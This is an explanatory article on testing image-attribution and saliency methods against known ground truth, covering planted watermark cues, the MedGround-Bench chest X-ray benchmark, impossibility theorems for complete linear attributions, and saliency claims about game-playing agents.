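One way to judge an attribution method is to test it where the experimenter already knows what the output depends on. Most people expect the dog to matter in a photograph of a dog, so a map that highlights it looks right to them, even if it is wrong because the network recognises dogs by their leads. Deletion and insertion tests avoid human expectations but still rely on a filler.

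Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that a "right answer" can be about the data or about the model. If the beak defines a species but a network recognizes that species by its feet, a correct map for that network marks the feet.

FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds by Hesse and colleagues, provides reference values for how much a model relies on each part of a bird. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The software can redraw a bird without its wings, showing the background behind them, and the resulting drop in the class score is the reference value for the wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not unusual input for the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes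 on black, so that filling a part with black truly removes it. But both versions remove only one part at a time, so they give redundant parts a value near zero, as occlusion does.

### Planting a cue

An experimenter can also make a network rely on something by planting it in the training images. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this with a white square in the corner of automobile pictures. The network was 98% accurate with the square and 63% without it. On marked pictures, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square every time. On clean pictures, it still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a pixel-level saliency map.

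The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, which is reasonable because a network that has learned to check for a square also gets information from an empty corner. But a method that highlighted the corner for every network would do just as well, so the test also needs a network that doesn't use the square.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with the watermark on half of each, and a third without it. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat on "dog", where 50 is guessing:

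| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first set relied on the watermark, since its performance fell 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The second set did about equally well in all three tests.

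The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a related method that averages over baselines. Wherever the watermark was present, its area got about twice the average importance, whichever way the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had predicted the class in training or had been evenly spread explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

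A further test reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the high values. The retrained networks were as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one other method now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This probably happened for the same reason that a black camera seemed unimportant against a black baseline.

The third set of networks provides weaker evidence against the maps. Their performance fell when watermarks appeared, and fell further when most of the watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that the unfamiliar mark pushed their output towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark may therefore be right about those networks. Even the second set may have used the watermark to discount it. The five methods also don't include occlusion or RISE, so the result is little evidence about methods that cover parts of the image. Changing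 the images and measuring performance again did reveal the reliance on the watermark.

### Maps that improve more than the network

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted three kinds of cue in pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background and a colour cast over the whole picture. They measured reliance directly, as accuracy on pictures showing only the clothing minus accuracy on pictures showing only the cue. With the corner square, accuracy was higher on the cue-only pictures even when the square's colour matched the right class in only half of the training images.

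They then tried to correct the networks by using the location of the clothing during training. One method added training pictures with everything but the clothing removed. Others penalised the network when its gradient map assigned importance to areas outside the clothing. The added pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the cue no longer predicted the class. The penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved up to 14 percentage points more of the map's importance onto the clothing.

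Training on the map thus improved the map more than the model's behaviour, which the map was supposed to describe. The improvement carried over well to other gradient-based maps, but less reliably to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat a faithfulness score as a measure of sensitivity to one kind of change in the image, not as evidence that the network uses the right features. In one setting with a strong background cue, training on the clothing alone made the network rely more on the clothing, yet a deletion-type score fell for all six attribution methods tested. A map that marks the corner square can also score very well if the network uses the square.

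The colour cast was the hardest cue to deal with because a mask can cut away the background but cannot separate the cast from the clothing.

### MedGround-Bench

Planted cues are artificial, and a network trained on them may behave differently from one in practical use. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, instead looked for real X-rays on which they could establish what an existing model depended on. Their test set, MedGround-Bench, starts from 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes in three public datasets. Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and the right answer is yes. A question stays in the set for a given model only if it passes three checks:

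1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer flips when RadEdit, a generative editor for X-rays, repaints the marked region with the instruction "No [finding]".
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit repaints everything outside the marked region, once with that instruction and once with "No abnormality".

They ran this on six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. Only about 5% of the combinations of model and question passed all three checks. That left 3,940 cases, including 1,880 in which the model answered directly and 2,060 in which it reasoned first. Gemma3-4B, for example, got 85% of the ImaGenome questions right when answering directly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three checks. A correct answer is evidently weak evidence that a model used the region a radiologist would point to.

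Xiong and colleagues then gave the original images to 11 existing attribution methods, converted each map into boxes and compared these with the experts' boxes. They also tested their own method, MedFocus, which works as follows:

1. Locate 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known outlines.
2. Black out a box around each part in turn, and around four pairs, such as both lungs.
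3. For each altered image, add up how much the log probability of each word in the model's original answer falls, ignoring any rises.
4. Report the part or pair with the largest total, or the whole image if none has a large enough effect.

The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both sets of boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Precision is the share of the method's area that lies inside the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of the experts' area that the method found. These are percentages for direct answers:

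| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 24.2 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 99.9 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 80.1 |

MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three datasets and kept most of its lead when the models reasoned before answering (53.0 on ImaGenome).

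### Full recall by marking nearly everything

Boxes from gradient-weighted attention covered 99.9% of the area experts had marked on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two datasets. A box around the entire picture would also cover all of that area. If a finding takes up 8% of an X-ray, such a box has 100% recall, but its precision and IoU are both 8%. The method's precision and IoU were also equal. Together with full recall, this means its boxes always contained the experts' boxes, wherever those were, so they must have covered most of the picture.

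Gradient-weighted attention marks nearly everything, but it still has a higher IoU than occlusion on ImaGenome because the experts' regions there are large. The maps all went through one fixed threshold, so Xiong and colleagues also tried tuning it for three of the methods. The average IoU over all direct-answer cases rose from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion and from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention averages 26.3 when each dataset is weighted by its number of cases, so the tuned methods only caught up with a method that hardly discriminates between regions. MedFocus, at 37.9, is clearly better.

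### The editor is a baseline too

RadEdit's repainted region is a baseline like any other generated content. A flipped answer shows that the model responds to the difference between the original region and RadEdit's version of a healthy one. If RadEdit also changed the texture of the lung or removed a tube, that change may have caused the flip. If RadEdit left traces of the finding, the case dropped out even though the model may have used the region. Using a different editor would probably leave a different set of questions.

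The checks also don't show that the model used only the marked region. Xiong and colleagues state that a retained region is necessary for the answer but may not be all the evidence, so a map that correctly marks a second clue elsewhere would lose precision. The filter also favours findings that are spread out. Cases with more than two marked regions made up 27.8% of the ImaGenome questions but 44.7% of those retained. Repainting a larger area probably flips answers more easily, and larger targets suit methods that report large boxes.

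MedFocus has two further advantages. The benchmark keeps cases in which replacing a region changes the answer, and MedFocus searches for such regions. It also takes its 11 parts of the chest from ImaGenome, where the experts' regions use the same list, so the correct box is often among its candidates from the start. On VinDR-CXR, where precise location matters more because the marked areas are small, MedFocus beat occlusion by only 1.3 points and had lower precision (16.0% against 22.1%). RISE used only 64 masks per image, compared with the thousands that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

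However, MedFocus scored higher with black boxes (37.9) than with RadEdit (32.3), so its lead doesn't come from using the same filler as the benchmark. To check that the effect wasn't just damage from black boxes, Xiong and colleagues blacked out either the part MedFocus had selected or a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected part covered and 0.57 with the opposite box covered. This control is useful, but it overstates the difference, because MedFocus had chosen the selected part for having the largest effect.

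### What a complete and linear map cannot tell

Some questions can't be answered from an attribution map, even with better benchmarks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties. Let φ_j be the value a method gives to feature j, such as a pixel.

- A method is complete if the values add up to the score minus its average over the baseline: Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(b)].
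- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, φ_j depends only on feature j's own function, value and baseline.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone wants to use φ_j to find out how the score responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The proof assumes that the feature's baseline at least sometimes lies outside that range, as black does for a mid-grey pixel. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

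Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any number φ, some model in the family has that behaviour and gets exactly that attribution. Four models of a single pixel show how. The pixel's value is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the question is what happens between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Model near 0.5 | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution, f(0.5) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
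| Flat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Steep | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Steep | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An attribution of 0 fits both a flat and a steep model, and so does 0.5. Extra pixels that have no effect don't change this, because linearity lets the method treat the first pixel on its own. Any rule for telling flat from steep by the attribution alone must therefore satisfy

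sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of recognising steep models and specificity the guaranteed rate of recognising flat ones. A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5. The same argument applies to telling whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score.

This is a worst-case result, and training could in principle produce only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on networks trained on three small image datasets. They used each method to predict whether changing one pixel by up to a tenth of its range would have an unusually large effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which suggests that the effects of single pixels are hard for every method to predict. The experiment is weaker evidence about regions as large as a dog's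 face.

Each attribution in the table correctly gives the effect of moving the pixel from 0 to 0.5, but it is a mistake to use these attributions to answer a different question. Occlusion with a black baseline would give the same numbers.

Testing the specific question directly avoids this, because the experimenter runs the model on the changes of interest and doesn't have to infer their effects from a summary. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version that tries n random values of the feature and calls the model sensitive if any of them moves the score enough. It never accuses an insensitive model, and it detects a sensitive one with a probability of at least

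1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect of interest and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five runs give about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for over 90%. That is the price of checking for any change at all in those pixels. Someone who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears needs two runs per photograph.

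### Stories about game-playing agents

Researchers often use a saliency map to explain a network's behaviour without testing the explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain networks trained to play video games. In all 46, the papers treated bright areas as a sign of what the network was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

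To make such stories testable, they suggested writing them in a fixed form: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three stories on networks trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game draws the changed scene, so the picture has no grey squares or smudges, but it may still show a situation the agent never reached in training.

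In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and skilled agents often dig a tunnel through it. The saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted or mirrored the bricks, the brightness didn't follow the tunnel, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. An agent that had learned about tunnels in general should treat them alike wherever they are, so this agent may have learned something about one location. The experiment only compared maps with other maps, and recording where the agent sends the ball would be a more direct test.

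The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Freezing the score, counting it down, resetting it now and then or replacing it with random numbers all reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. The brightness of the score stayed much the same, and the correlation between the change in performance and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. So the displayed score affected play, as the map suggested, but the map was little help in predicting how much harm a particular change would do.

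The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them, because enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance and brightness had no consistent relation. Moving enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

These results cover one type of agent in two games, and other agents may well aim at tunnels. The conclusion in the paper's title is still sensible. A saliency map is a good source of hypotheses, which then need to be tested in separate experiments.

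### Matching claims to evidence

The same applies to three things that people often conclude from a map of a photograph or scan. Each one predicts what should happen when someone changes the image:

| Claim | Results that support it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model uses the snow" | "Polar bear" falls when grass or rock replaces the snow, and falls less after an equally large change elsewhere. Adding snow behind other animals raises it. | Over many photographs, replacing the snow makes no difference, whether the bear is visible or hidden. |
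| "It ignores the background" | The score hardly moves over many photographs and many kinds of background, including changes of colour and light. | Any repeatable change in the score when only the background changes. |
| "It looks at the lesion" | The answer changes when the lesion disappears but not after a similar edit elsewhere, and changes back when someone adds the lesion to the healthy version. | The answer stays the same after several different methods have removed the lesion. |

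A bright area over the snow on the map isn't enough to show that the model relies on the snow, since the watermark was bright even for networks that didn't rely on it. The replacement must not be snow, which rules out an inpainter that continues the scene. Hiding the bear matters because either the bear or the snow alone may be enough for the model to recognise a polar bear. A claim about how the model recognises polar bears needs many photographs, since one can only show that the snow mattered in that photograph.

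"It ignores the background" is the hardest of the three claims to support, because one counterexample refutes it however many other scores stay unchanged. High accuracy on cut-out objects doesn't establish it, since a network can recognise an object alone and still misclassify it when the background conflicts. A better test puts objects on mismatched backgrounds, as Waterbirds does, and tracks the score as well as the label. A test that only cuts out the background would miss the colour cast that Dembinsky and colleagues planted, so the experimenter should also vary the colour of the whole picture. A supportable claim gives a limit, such as "none of these 20 backgrounds changed the score by more than 0.02".

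Large attention weights on the lesion are enough to support the third claim if "looks at" refers to attention weights. But if it refers to what determines the answer, accuracy is weak evidence, because a model that says yes to every question about a visible finding is always right. Such a model would still say yes after the lesion was removed, which would show that its answer didn't depend on the lesion.

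If removing the lesion doesn't change the model's answer, the edit may have left part of the lesion behind, or the scan may contain a second sign of the same disease, such as an enlarged heart alongside fluid in the lungs. Before concluding that the model ignored the lesion, the experimenter should ask a radiologist to check the edited scan, and should then remove any other signs of the disease.
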